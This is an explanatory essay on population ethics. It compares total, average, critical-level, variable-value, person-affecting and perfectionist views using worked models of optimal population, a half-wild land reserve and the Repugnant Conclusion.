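The best consumption level is the one at which each unit of consumption produces the most welfare. It depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value, which economists measure with η (eta). When η is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter. For the usual family of welfare functions, the best level is η^(1/(η−1)) times the level at which life is neutral.

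| η | Value of another dollar after consumption doubles | Best consumption ÷ zero-level consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.72 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 13% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.59 |

Greaves takes 1.5 to 4 as the plausible range of η, which puts the best level of consumption at only about 1.5 to 2.25 times that of a neutral life. The first gains above the neutral level are the largest, so once people have them, the same resources do more good by supporting another person than by making existing people richer. This will be hard to accept for someone who feels sure that people in the best feasible world would consume many times the neutral amount, though Greaves thinks it unclear whether intuition requires that much.

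Anthony Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, works out the case where η is 1 in dollars. If a life on $1.25 a day, the international extreme poverty line at the time, is neutral, the best level is 2.72 times as much, or $3.40 a day. The world average was more than seven times that, so on the total view the same resources should have supported more than seven times as many people. But this result depends heavily on the level at which life is neutral. If that were $12 a day, the best level would be about $33, and the world would already have had too many people.

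Inequality also changes the best population size. Suppose half of the people get one and a half times the average and the other half get half of it. On Atkinson's assumptions, the best average rises from $3.40 to about $3.90, and the best population falls by 13 per cent, because unequal shares produce less welfare. A total view may therefore favour a smaller population in the actual, unequal world than in an equal one, although Atkinson shows that other welfare functions can reverse this effect.

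The choice of η, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, is partly ethical, because economists often choose a high η to express dislike of inequality and risk. Dasgupta notes in *Birth and Death* that the stronger this dislike, the closer the best standard of living comes to the zero level, a long-known result shown in the last column of the table. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the economist Eric Maskin doubts both reasons for a high η. He argues that dislike of inequality belongs in the rule for combining people's welfare, and that attitudes to risk have little to do with a choice that involves no risk. If he is right, η may be lower and the best standard of living further above the zero level, although extra consumption may still add less to people's welfare as they grow richer.

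When people also produce things, each additional person reduces what is left for others only by what they consume minus what they add to output. The best population is therefore larger than in the fixed case, and consumption is closer to the zero level. Atkinson notes that if machines come to do most of the work, additional people add less to output and the best population shrinks.

### Putting a reserve into the model

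None of these models contains wild land. Adding some shows how much a reserve would have to do for people to justify the land it takes up. The result is an illustration, and it depends on the following assumptions:

- K is the stock of usable resources when people use all the land, and s is the reserve share, so people can use only K(1 − s).
- Consumption per head is c = (K(1 − s)/N)^0.5. This is the square-root rule behind Dasgupta's figure of 3.3 billion, and it means that doubling the population leaves each person with 29 per cent less.
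- Welfare per person is a + b − 1/c. Without a reserve, people would approach a as their consumption grew without limit, and 1/c is what they lose because it is limited. The last part, b, is what the reserve adds to each life.

Total welfare is N times welfare per person:

total = N(a + b) − N^1.5 ÷ (K(1 − s))^0.5

The best population then follows in three steps:

1. Another person adds (a + b) − 1.5 × (N/(K(1 − s)))^0.5 to the total. Set this to zero.
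2. Solve for N, which gives a best population of (4/9)(a + b)² K(1 − s).
3. Put this N back into the formulas. Welfare per head is (a + b)/3, and total welfare is (4/27)(a + b)³ K(1 − s).

Keeping half the land wild halves K(1 − s). It therefore beats having no reserve only if the improvement in people's lives at least doubles the other factor, which means that

(1 + b/a)³ > 2

so b must be more than about 26 per cent of a. The sum a + b appears as a cube because better lives count twice over. They raise welfare per head in proportion, and they also make it worthwhile to have more people, since lives stay above the zero level on less consumption.

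With a at 9 and K at 1 billion, the model gives the same curve as the earlier table, apart from the fixed burdens.

| Land use | Best population | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 36 billion | 3.0 | 108 billion |
| Half wild, b = 2 | 27 billion | 3.7 | 99 billion |
| Half wild, b = 3 | 32 billion | 4.0 | 128 billion |

When b is 2, people in the half-wild world are better off than they would be without a reserve, but there are too few of them for that world to be better on the total view. On that view, the lives that the reserve displaces are part of the loss.

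A benefit of 26 per cent of a is very large. On the survey ladder from 0 to 10, if 2 is neutral and 10 is the best life that consumption can buy, a is 8 and the reserve would have to add 2.1 steps to every life. That is more than the gap in average life satisfaction between the Netherlands and the world. Because a world without a reserve could still have city parks, b includes only the benefits of wild land beyond those that parks provide. Studies of nature and health give no reason to expect scenery and solitude to add this much, and solitude would shrink as the population grew. On these assumptions, most of b would have to come from protection against disasters, such as an unstable climate.

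### The same test with the population held fixed

If the reserve does not change the number of people, the test on both the total and average views is whether each person is better off. Losing half the land multiplies 1/c by the square root of 2, an increase of 41 per cent. In a world of 9 billion people, close to today's population, 1/c is 3 in the example, so b must exceed 1.24, or 14 per cent of a. With 36 billion people, 1/c is 6 and b must exceed 28 per cent of a. The total view requires slightly less, 26 per cent, when the population can adjust, because it can then shrink to fit the smaller resources.

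| Reserve share | Best population each time, total view | Fixed at 36 billion | Fixed at 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 13% | 13% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 26% | 28% | 14% |
| 75% | 59% | 67% | 33% |

Each figure is the smallest b, as a percentage of a, at which the reserve beats having none. The b needed to justify a reserve is therefore about half as large at today's population as at the total view's optimum. Even if reserving half is better than reserving nothing, a smaller share may be better still. On the total view, going from 30 to 50 per cent is worthwhile only if it raises a + b by another 12 per cent. If the first 30 per cent already supplies most of the benefits, the other 20 per cent may not be worth what people would give up for it.

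Changing any of three assumptions could alter these figures a great deal. First, the model treats every hectare as equally useful, but governments tend to protect poor land. If the wild half held only a fifth of the usable resources, b would need to be only about 8 per cent of a. Second, the square root implies that resources matter to output as much as people do. Replacing the model's 50 per cent share for resources with Eden and Kuruc's hypothetical 15 per cent lowers the required b to about 9.5 per cent of a, and using the 3 per cent they measured lowers it to 2 per cent. Third, the model assumes that each person gets the same b however many people there are, which is true of a stable climate or the survival of tigers but not of solitude.

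The first two changes make a large reserve much easier to justify. If half the land can stay wild with little loss of production, even the total view may favour the reserve. The model's answer therefore depends mainly on how much production the wild land would have supported, and the reserve's effect on the number of people matters only through that production.

### What the average view recommends

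In the reserve model without fixed burdens, every additional person lowers everyone's consumption, so the average view favours the smallest possible population. Maskin says the best number in such a model is zero, and agrees with Dasgupta that the average view is not worth analysing there. The average view gives a sensible answer only if people benefit one another, as they do when they share the cost of discoveries. Maskin thinks such benefits are real, and that output may at first grow faster than the population as people specialise. With such benefits, the best population on the average view is positive, but much smaller than on the total view.

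With the fixed burden of 4/N back in the example, average welfare without a reserve is highest at 4 billion people, where it is 6. With half the land wild, it is highest at 3.2 billion, where it is 5.2 + b. On the average view, Half-Earth is therefore better if b exceeds 0.78, or about 9 per cent of a. That is about a third of the benefit required on the total view, where the threshold stays at 26 per cent because the fixed burden takes the same amount from the total in both worlds. People who favour a smaller population, such as those who would move towards 2 to 4 billion, have good reason to like the average view.

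The two views can nevertheless agree about particular policies. Mark Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to climate change, which is likely to lower average welfare and reduce the number of people in future. Both views therefore favour cutting emissions about as fast as politics allows. Both would similarly oppose damage to wild land that threatened people's lives as well as their comfort. They disagree about land that could safely support either wildlife or more people.

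### The Repugnant Conclusion in theory

The best-known objection to the total view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared a population of at least 10 billion people, all with excellent lives, with a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, the second population is better if it is large enough, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In Ord's numerical example, the larger population has a thousand times as many people with lives a hundredth as good, so its total welfare is ten times as great.

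Most philosophers who have written on the subject reject the conclusion, but there is a strong argument for it. Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, uses three worlds:

| World | People | Welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million, and 99 million more | 101 and 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+ | 3 | 300 million | 3 |

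A+ seems better than A, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have higher average welfare, equally distributed. If both judgments are right, Z should be better than A. Repeating the argument with larger numbers leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny one of these steps, usually the first. Some people doubt that adding lives barely above zero improves a world, or think that it makes the world worse when it brings great inequality. Huemer replies that everyone who would exist in either world has reason to prefer A+, including the 99 million, who would rather live at 1 than not live. People who think that nobody loses by never existing will not be persuaded. But denying the step has a real drawback, because it means calling A+ no better than A although nobody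 in A+ has any complaint.

Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse. People tend to ask which world they would rather live in, which leaves out how many others get to live. They cannot picture the difference between a million and a billion, and they find it hard to imagine a life that is only slightly good without imagining a bad one. These points weaken the intuition but don't show it to be false, because someone might correct for all of them and still think that no number of dull lives makes up for the loss of every excellent one.

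### The Repugnant Conclusion in practice

The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but in practice it need not recommend a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Huemer describes the view as repugnant in theory but congenial in practice. The theoretical conclusion compares any populations that can be imagined, while the practical one compares only feasible outcomes. Greaves states the practical conclusion as the claim that, for every feasible outcome, some other feasible outcome is better even though nobody in it has more than a tiny amount of welfare. The total view implies this claim only if the feasible combinations of population size and welfare have an unusual shape.

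The reserve model shows why. With a at 9, K at 1 billion and no reserve, total welfare is highest at 108 billion, with 36 billion people who each have a welfare of 3. In theory, 2 trillion people with a welfare of 0.06 would have a higher total, 120 billion, but the model's planet cannot support them, because welfare per person falls to zero at 81 billion people. At 80 billion people it is 0.06, which gives a total of 4.5 billion, about a twenty-fourth of the highest total. Near the zero level, additional people have almost no welfare themselves but still take resources from everyone else.

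The strength of this reassurance depends on the shape of the curve. At the model's optimum, people have a third of the welfare they could approach with unlimited consumption, which many would not call a good life even if it is well above zero. If natural resources contributed only 3 per cent of output, welfare at the optimum would be only about 3 per cent of that maximum. On the same ladder, where 2 is neutral and 10 is the most that consumption can give, people would rate their lives at about 2.2. So if natural resources matter this little to output, keeping half the Earth wild would reduce output very little, but the total view's optimum would also be close to the world that Parfit found repugnant.

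That extreme result is unlikely to hold. The 3 per cent comes from today's economy, in which land is still fairly plentiful, and the share would probably rise as billions more people competed for space, water and places to release heat. Average welfare might then stay high for a long time and fall steeply later, as in one of Huemer's graphs. If so, the best population on the total view comes shortly before the steep fall, while people are still well off. A slow, steady decline is more dangerous on the total view, because each small loss in welfare looks worth accepting for the sake of more people. The practical objection to the total view therefore depends on whether welfare would fall suddenly or gradually as the population grew, and the evidence on carrying capacity does not settle this.

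Maskin reports Dasgupta's answer to Parfit: any life above the zero level is a good one, so a world of such lives should not repel anyone. People who recoil from it may have set the zero level too low. Maskin agrees with the logic but thinks Parfit has a point in one narrow setting. Parents want more for their children than lives that are merely worth living, and someone deciding how many people to create might reasonably feel the same.

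### Objections to the average view

The average view is an alternative to the total view for anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has worse problems. Ord wrote in 2014 that he knew of no philosopher who still defended it. The simplest objection is that killing people whose lives are below average would raise the average among the survivors, if it did the survivors no harm. Defenders can avoid this by averaging over everyone who ever lives. People who are killed then still count, and cutting short a life worth living lowers the average.

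Averaging over all time creates another difficulty. Suppose a couple on an isolated island are deciding whether to have a child, who would have a good life and never affect anyone elsewhere. On the average view, the answer depends on whether the child would be better off than the average person in the rest of the world, and a timeless average also counts the dead. In Parfit's example, if the ancient Egyptians were happier than historians think, there would be less reason to have children now. Huemer and Ord both find it absurd that lives with no connection to the child should matter in this way.

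The average view can also favour adding people who suffer over adding people who are happy. Take 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −50 lowers the average to 99.9, while adding 1,000 people at 50 lowers it to 75. On the average view the first change is better, although it creates a life not worth living and the second creates a thousand good ones. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Huemer shows that any view that gives some weight to the average can lead to it.

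Ord thinks Parfit's "Hell Three" may be the strongest objection to the average view. Nearly everyone in this imaginary world has a life much worse than nothing, and their tyrants truthfully promise that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. The average view implies that it would be better to have these children, because they would raise average welfare. But each child's life would be bad for that child, and nobody would gain from it. The Repugnant Conclusion looks less damaging to the total view when compared with these cases than it does in isolation.

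The average view can also lead to conclusions like Parfit's once other people already exist. Budolfson and Spears point out that choices about population add people to a world that already has a past. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 billion past lives had an average welfare of −2. Adding 10 billion excellent lives at 10 would raise the average to −0.9. Adding 2 trillion lives at 0.01 would raise it to −0.09, so the average view favours the second option. The total view favours the excellent lives, because they add 100 billion units of welfare while the 2 trillion lives add only 20 billion. The example assumes that past lives were worse than nothing on average, which may not be true, but it shows that the average view does not always avoid such conclusions.

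Suppose that the past was less gloomy, and that the 100 billion people who have lived so far had an average welfare of 2. If 20 billion future people live at 6, the average over all time will be 2.7. If 60 billion live at 5, it will be 3.1. Budolfson and Spears conclude that, if future people are better off than past people, the average view can favour a larger future population even if each person in it is somewhat worse off than they would be in a smaller one. Someone who supports a small population to raise average welfare must therefore either leave the dead out of the average, which brings back the objection about killing, or accept that the timeless average may favour billions more people.

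## Other ways of ranking populations of different sizes

Because both the total and the average view have consequences that many people reject, philosophers and economists have proposed several alternatives. Two imaginary worlds make them easier to compare. World W has 4 billion people at a welfare of 80 and keeps half its land wild. World D has 40 billion people at a welfare of 30 and little wild land. On this scale, 0 is the zero level and 100 is about the best life anyone could have. If 0 is step 2 on the survey ladder and 100 is step 10, people in W would rate their lives at 8.4, higher than the average in any country today. People in D would rate theirs at 4.4, about a step below the present world average.

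Total welfare is 320 billion in W and 1,200 billion in D, so the total view favours D, while the average view favours W. The welfare figures already include the benefits people get from wild land, and the example assumes that both worlds can last. Going from W to D adds 36 billion people and 880 billion units of welfare, or about 24.4 units for each additional person. Much of the disagreement below is about whether that is enough to make D better.

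### Critical-level views

On a critical-level view, an additional life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level c, which is higher than the zero level. The value of a world is then

N × (average welfare − c)

W and D are equally good when 4 × (80 − c) = 40 × (30 − c). This gives 36c = 880, so c is about 24.4.

| Critical level | Value of W (billions) | Value of D (billions) | Better world |
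|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 320 | 1,200 | D |
| 10 | 280 | 800 | D |
| 20 | 240 | 400 | D |
| 24.4 | 222 | 222 | equal |
| 30 | 200 | 0 | W |
| 40 | 160 | −400 | W |

On the ladder, 24.4 is just below step 4. Someone who thinks a life at step 4 is good enough to make the world better should therefore choose D. Anyone who sets the critical level at 30 must accept that the 40 billion lives in D add nothing, even though the people living them have reason to be glad of their lives.

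These views lead to a milder form of the Repugnant Conclusion, because a large enough population just above the critical level ranks above a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, finds this much less repugnant if the lives just above that level are reasonably good, as the philosopher John Broome supposes. But the formula also implies that adding lives between zero and the critical level makes the world worse. With c at 25, adding 40 billion people at 20 lowers the world's value by 200 billion, while adding 1 billion people in torment at −100 lowers it by only 125 billion. Creating the tormented people would then be the lesser evil, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. Parfit thinks the name is unfair, since supporters of the view would regret the tormented lives, but he cannot see how such a view could be true.

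Another version treats lives between zero and the critical level as neither good nor bad for the world. If the critical level is 30, the world would then be no worse if the 40 billion people in D had lives at 1 instead of 30. Parfit calls this the Callous Conclusion.

### Views on which numbers matter less and less

Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, multiply average welfare by a function of population size. Each additional person raises that function by less than the one before, and it never passes some limit. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe such views as resembling the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. A simple example is

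value = average welfare × N ÷ (N + k)

where k is the population at which the function reaches half its limit. W then scores 320 ÷ (4 + k) and D scores 1,200 ÷ (40 + k), with k in billions. The scores are equal when k is about 9.1 billion. W is better if k is smaller than that, and D if it is larger. Nobody has a principled way to choose k, and as Tarsney and Thomas point out, the function can stay almost straight up to any size, so some variable-value view will always agree with the total view about a given pair.

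Parfit's main objection is that the limit also applies to suffering. With k at 9.1 billion, raising the number of people living at −50 from 100 billion to 1 trillion would make the world only 8 per cent worse, but the misery of the last billion is surely as bad as that of the first. If the limit applied only to good lives, a large enough world with one life of torment for every million good ones would be worse than an empty world, because the value of the good lives would stop growing while the suffering kept adding up.

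Rank-discounted views also limit how much value extra people can add. They rank people from worst off to best off and give each person slightly less weight than the one before. When everyone is equally well off, as in W and in D, these views work just like variable-value views, so the verdict depends on how fast the weights fall. Tarsney and Thomas show that, on these views, adding excellent lives to an unequal world can make it worse merely because many slightly better lives already exist, an odd result they call the Snobbish Conclusion.

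### Different people in each world

Some philosophers hold person-affecting views, which judge a choice by whom it affects instead of adding up welfare. Jan Narveson (1967) argued that only effects on people matter in deciding what to do. On his view, if failing to create happy people would affect nobody, there is no duty to create them.

Person-affecting views face Parfit's non-identity problem. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have come from a different egg and sperm and been somebody else. A policy that moves people into dense cities changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries W and D would probably have nobody in common. The people of D could not complain that their ancestors had cleared the wild land, because without the clearing they would not have existed. Neither world would then be worse for anyone, so a strict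 person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer either.

The strict view also gives no ranking in some cases that look easy. Suppose D had only 4 billion people, all still at 30. On this view, there would be nothing wrong with ruining the planet so that they lived at 30 when a different 4 billion could have lived at 80. In 1984 Parfit proposed a principle for such cases: if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Parfit's principle handles the easy case but not a choice between 4 billion and 40 billion people.

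A weaker idea is that adding people is neutral, neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, tests three theories against this intuition and finds it hard to fit into any coherent theory. Suppose planners could add a billion people to W at 60, or the same billion at 30. If both enlarged worlds were exactly as good as W, they would be as good as each other, but the one with the billion at 60 is much better for those people and worse for nobody. One reply is that the enlarged worlds cannot be compared precisely with W. But then a change that added people and harmed those already there might also count as no worse than W, which defeats the purpose of a view meant to protect people from harm.

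In a paper published in 2017, after his death, Parfit suggested that people can benefit from coming into existence. He proposed that an outcome is better in one way if it gives people a larger sum of benefits, and in another way if it benefits each person more. D gives the larger sum and W benefits each person more, so ranking them requires a further rule for weighing total benefit against benefit per person.

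### Is wilderness one of "the best things in life"?

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, tried perfectionism as another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Lives in that conclusion's huge population might contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes". He suggested that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is a change for the worse even if it brings people a great net benefit.

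The 2016 paper develops this into a view about whole lives. On this view, every life worth living adds value, and the value of more such lives has no upper limit. But enough high-quality lives are better than any number of lives that are much less good in certain ways. This ordering is called lexical because it works like a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the first letters are the same.

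Two objections seem to rule this out. The first is that if value were a number, something that grew without limit would eventually pass any fixed amount. Parfit replies that value need not behave like a number. Bach and Einstein both achieved more than many minor composers and scientists, but it does not follow that one achieved more than the other by an exact amount, or that they were exactly equal. The second objection is that lives could worsen from excellent to dull in tiny steps, and no single step could matter so much. Parfit replies that there is no sharp boundary, only zones in which lives are too different to rank precisely.

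If the lives in D lack the best things, W is better no matter how many people D has. Wilderness is plausibly one of those things, especially if Mill was right about solitude. People can copy a symphony, but an ancient forest is very hard to replace once they have cleared it.

Several things weaken the argument. Most of the measured benefits of nature come from places near home, and many people in W would seldom visit the wild half. D would still have Mozart, and with ten times as many people would probably produce more great music and discoveries. A welfare of 30 also doesn't mean that a life is drab. Parfit describes a "roller-coaster" world where lives contain all the best things but are barely worth living because they also contain much that is bad. D might be a little like that, with love, music and science alongside crowding and noise. Perfectionism therefore supports W only if wilderness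 is one of the best things for many people and nothing in D can take its place.

Budolfson and Spears object to any theory that puts superior goods before all others within each life, because it would justify severe intestinal pain for nearly everyone to give one well-off person another minute of opera. Parfit's version compares large groups of people with high-quality lives, so it may escape this example. But Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that it still leads to a conclusion only a little better than the one Parfit wanted to avoid.

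### Dasgupta's middle course

Dasgupta's 2019 book *Time and the Generations*, which contains the essay "Birth and Death", proposes a compromise called Generation-Relative Utilitarianism. It takes the standpoint of people deciding whether to have children. They care about the welfare of children they might have, but less than about their own welfare and that of the children they already have. Once a child is born, they share equally with it. If N₀ people exist, N₁ more could be added, and everyone would then have the same welfare, the value is

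(N₀ + μ × N₁) × welfare per person

where μ is the weight of a possible person, between 0 and 1.

Suppose W already exists and its people could add 36 billion others by giving up the wild land and sharing the results. Keeping W is worth 320 billion. Moving to D is worth 120 billion for the existing people, whose welfare falls to 30, plus μ × 1,080 billion for the others, so D is better only if μ is above about 0.19. If D already exists, all 40 billion people count fully, so D is worth 1,200 billion, while a world with only 4 billion of them at 80 would be worth 320 billion. People alive today, considering a time after they have all died, would give everyone in both worlds the same reduced weight, so they would also choose D.

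Critics call a theory incoherent if its ranking changes with the viewpoint. Dasgupta replies that the incoherence arises only if someone tries to judge the worlds from no particular viewpoint, and that real choices always start from some existing population. Dasgupta (1988), in *Lives and well-being*, had already argued that we should not expect an overall ethical ordering when the size of future generations is a matter of choice. *Optimum Population, Global Inequality, and Environmental Constraints* makes a similar case for starting from actual decision-makers on a finite planet instead of an ideal planner. But such a ranking would not provide what people usually want from one, an answer they can share with later generations.

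The best population depends heavily on the weight. In the earlier model without a reserve, where welfare per person is 9 − √N with N in billions, the total view's best population was 36 billion. With today's 8.3 billion people as the starting point, a weight of 0.5 lowers this to about 30 billion, and with a weight of 0.2, adding anyone makes the outcome worse.

Dasgupta's own figures are much lower because they also include an estimate of what the biosphere can supply. Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?* reports an optimum of 0.5 to 5 billion people. A chapter of the book by Aisha and Partha Dasgupta uses a simpler form of the calculation that later gave 3.3 billion. It estimates that the Earth can support 3.5 billion people on $20,000 a year each, or 7 billion on $10,000. A revised version put the best sustainable population at 1.8 billion. W's 4 billion people fall within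 the range of 0.5 to 5 billion, while D's population is eight times the upper end. Anyone who thinks technology could make D sustainable can accept Dasgupta's ethics and still reject these numbers.

Cafaro, a philosopher who wants people to share the planet more justly with other species, halves the range to between 0.25 and 2.5 billion if half the Earth is set aside for wildlife. His calculation, like the reserve model, treats every hectare as equally useful. If the wild half held only a fifth of what people could use, the range would be 0.4 to 4 billion.

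Maskin points out that if people may favour themselves, each individual could give less weight to everyone else, including others of the same generation. Maskin does not recommend this, but argues that Dasgupta has to explain why partiality should apply only between generations. When families rather than whole generations decide, parents also put their own children ahead of other people's. They give too little weight to the costs that an additional child imposes on others, so the population ends up larger.

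The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more sympathetic to partiality of this kind. In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* (2019), he defends giving less weight to later generations because they are less closely related to us. He argues that most of the apparent limits of this idea disappear when the question is how a whole society should discount the future.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

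Parfit's best-known argument on the subject shows how hard it is to hold on to the belief that W is better than D. Like Huemer's argument, it needs a third world, here called W+. In W+, the 4 billion people of W live exactly as before, with their wild half, and another 36 billion live at 20 on a distant planet that neither helps nor harms them. Each of these claims is plausible:

1. W+ is not worse than W. The additional people have lives worth living, and nobody else is affected.
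2. D is better than W+. Suppose the same 40 billion people live in both. W's people fall from 80 to 30 and lose 200 billion units between them, while the others rise from 20 to 30 and gain 360 billion. Everyone is then equal.
3. If D is better than W+, and W+ is not worse than W, then D is not worse than W. If W were better than D, it would also have to be better than W+.
4. D is worse than W.

The four claims cannot all be true, so each theory has to reject at least one. The total view rejects the fourth. The average view and any critical-level view with c above 20 reject the first, because they imply that adding the 36 billion people makes the world worse. A critical-level view with c between 20 and 24.4 oddly implies this while still ranking D above W. A perfectionist can reject the second claim if the move to D destroys the wild half, and with it the best things in W+.

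Parfit's appeal to imprecision does not refute any of the first three claims. It therefore does not support the claim that W is better than D, though it allows that neither is better. It does stop the argument from continuing down to a vast population with lives barely worth living, because "not worse than" does not carry over from one comparison to the next. In Parfit's example, being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but the first writer's career is still worse than the second's.

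Dasgupta's view changes the paradox because possible people count for less than existing people. If possible people have a weight of 0.15, W's people value W+ at 428 billion, W at 320 billion and D at 282 billion, so they would like to add the others as long as those people stayed at 20 and far away. Once the others exist, however, everyone counts fully, and D beats W+ by 1,200 billion to 1,040 billion. Adding the others would therefore lead W's people to the outcome they liked least. Maskin's advice to Dasgupta addresses this problem. Dasgupta has each generation take later choices as given, whereas Maskin would have it foresee how its own choices will change them. A generation with that foresight would stay in W.

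The example needs the distant planet because on a single Earth, 36 billion more people would take wild land and resources from the others, so the first claim would not apply. The paradox tests principles and does not describe a choice anyone will face.

### Impossibility theorems and the 2021 statement

The paradox might seem to reflect a shortage of good theories. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that the problem is deeper. Any ranking based only on people's welfare that meets three modest conditions must lead to at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The conditions are:

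- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding the same number of people with very low positive welfare.

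The unwelcome conclusions are the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and an Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, in which a perfectly equal population is worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. Arrhenius later proved further theorems with weaker conditions. The theorems show that anyone who rejects D because the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion has to accept something else that looks wrong, though not that every theory is equally bad. Anyone who rejects D for that reason should say what they accept instead.

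In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, agree that a theory may be adequate even if it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that we have no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles lead there, and that a theory's other properties matter too and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy.

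The signatories agree on these points for different reasons. Some share Huemer's distrust of intuitions about huge numbers. Others think that the idea of a life barely worth living is too unclear to test a theory with, or that the conclusion will never matter in practice. The statement also mentions that Parfit, late in life, came to think some of his own reasoning was mistaken, because an implausible conclusion is not enough to refute a strong argument. Some signatories, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö, had long defended the Repugnant Conclusion, so the statement is not a survey of the field. But it does remove one quick argument for W, that any theory favouring D must be wrong because of what it implies in imaginary cases.

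*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) aims to find a ranking that avoids both conclusions without dropping the standard axioms of population economics. Arrhenius's theorem still implies that any such ranking violates one of his three conditions or leads to the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

### Average views and the lives of the past

The average view appears to be the safest ground for W. But a timeless average also counts the dead, and their welfare can change its verdict. Tarsney and Thomas extend this point to the whole "background population", meaning everyone whose life will be the same whichever option people choose. If it contains Z people with an average welfare of c, adding W changes the overall average by

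4 × (80 − c) ÷ (4 + Z)

and adding D changes it by 40 × (30 − c) ÷ (40 + Z), with Z in billions. When Z is very large, the two denominators are almost the same, so the ranking depends on the numerators. These are exactly the critical-level values of W and D, with the background average as the critical level. Variable-value views end up in the same place.

If the background average is 0, the overall averages are:

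| Background population | Average with W | Average with D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 |
| 9.1 billion | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 109 billion | 2.8 | 8.1 |

About 117 billion people have ever been born, according to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, so roughly 109 billion have died. If they are the background population, the average view favours D unless their average welfare was above about 22, or step 3.8 on the ladder. Perhaps half of all children born before modern times died in childhood, so the average may well have been lower than that.

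This result depends on how long the two worlds last. If both lasted for twelve successive lifetimes, nearly a thousand years, each would have twelve times as many people, and with a background average of 0 the threshold would rise from 9.1 billion to 109 billion. The number of past humans would only just reach that threshold. If the worlds lasted longer, an average that counts only humans would favour W again.

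Counting past animals would change that. Tarsney and Thomas very conservatively assume that only mammals have welfare and that 100 billion of them have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, each living about ten years, which makes some 660,000 trillion past mammals. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years would give hundreds of times more. Most of these animals were small and short-lived, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly below it. An average view that includes them ranks W and D almost exactly as the total view does, and chooses D. If the background average were −1, this view would count adding 40 billion people living at −0.5 as an improvement.

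Someone might count a mouse for less than a person. Tarsney and Thomas weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using mice to represent them all, and get the equivalent of about 23 trillion human lives. That would be enough to favour D if the two worlds lasted up to about 200,000 years.

A defender of the average view could instead count only people whose lives are still to come, which restores the verdict for W. Tarsney and Thomas reply that planners at different times would then work against one another. Suppose an early planner must create either a life at 0, which will end before a later planner decides, or a life at −1, which will still be going on then. The later planner will create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

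If the early planner creates the life at 0, the later one ignores it and picks the single person at 6, which makes the overall average 3. If the early planner creates the life at −1, the later one must include it and picks the three people at 5, because the average is then 3.5 instead of 2.5. The early planner therefore creates the miserable life, although a life at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have been better by both planners' standards.

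Counting only humans is a more natural way to keep the verdict for W, since the comparison is about human welfare. But the average view then favours W only if the past was fairly good for people or the two worlds last a very long time.

Budolfson and Spears draw a stronger conclusion from similar reasoning. They widen the definition of the Repugnant Conclusion to include cases where people add lives to an existing population, and prove that the total, average, critical-level and variable-value views all lead to it in some of these cases. They infer that no plausible theory can avoid it. Supporters of the average view can object that the wider definition covers different things. The average view prefers a huge number of dull lives because they raise the average of an already miserable population more than fewer excellent lives would, which is not why the total view prefers them. This answers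 the charge that the two views share a single fault, but the average view still ranks the dull lives above the excellent ones.

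## How the comparison changes when all future generations are counted

At a single moment, the total view favours World D, whose 40 billion people have 1,200 billion units of welfare, over the half-wild World W, which has 320 billion. But if W lasts more than 3.75 times as long as D, it contains more welfare over its whole history, and the total view favours W.

A person-year is one year of one person's life. Twenty billion people over 1,000 years live 20 trillion person-years, or 250 billion lives of 80 years. Five billion people over 10,000 years live 50 trillion person-years, or 625 billion such lives. If the lives are equally good, the smaller population is better on the total view, and it can also leave more land wild. The larger population would need lives two and a half times as good to match the smaller one's total welfare.

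The smaller population comes out ahead in this example only because the larger one ends sooner. If 20 billion people could shrink to 5 billion after 1,000 years and leave the planet unharmed, the total would be 65 trillion person-years, more than in either alternative. The smaller population has the higher total only if the larger one does lasting damage or makes extinction more likely.

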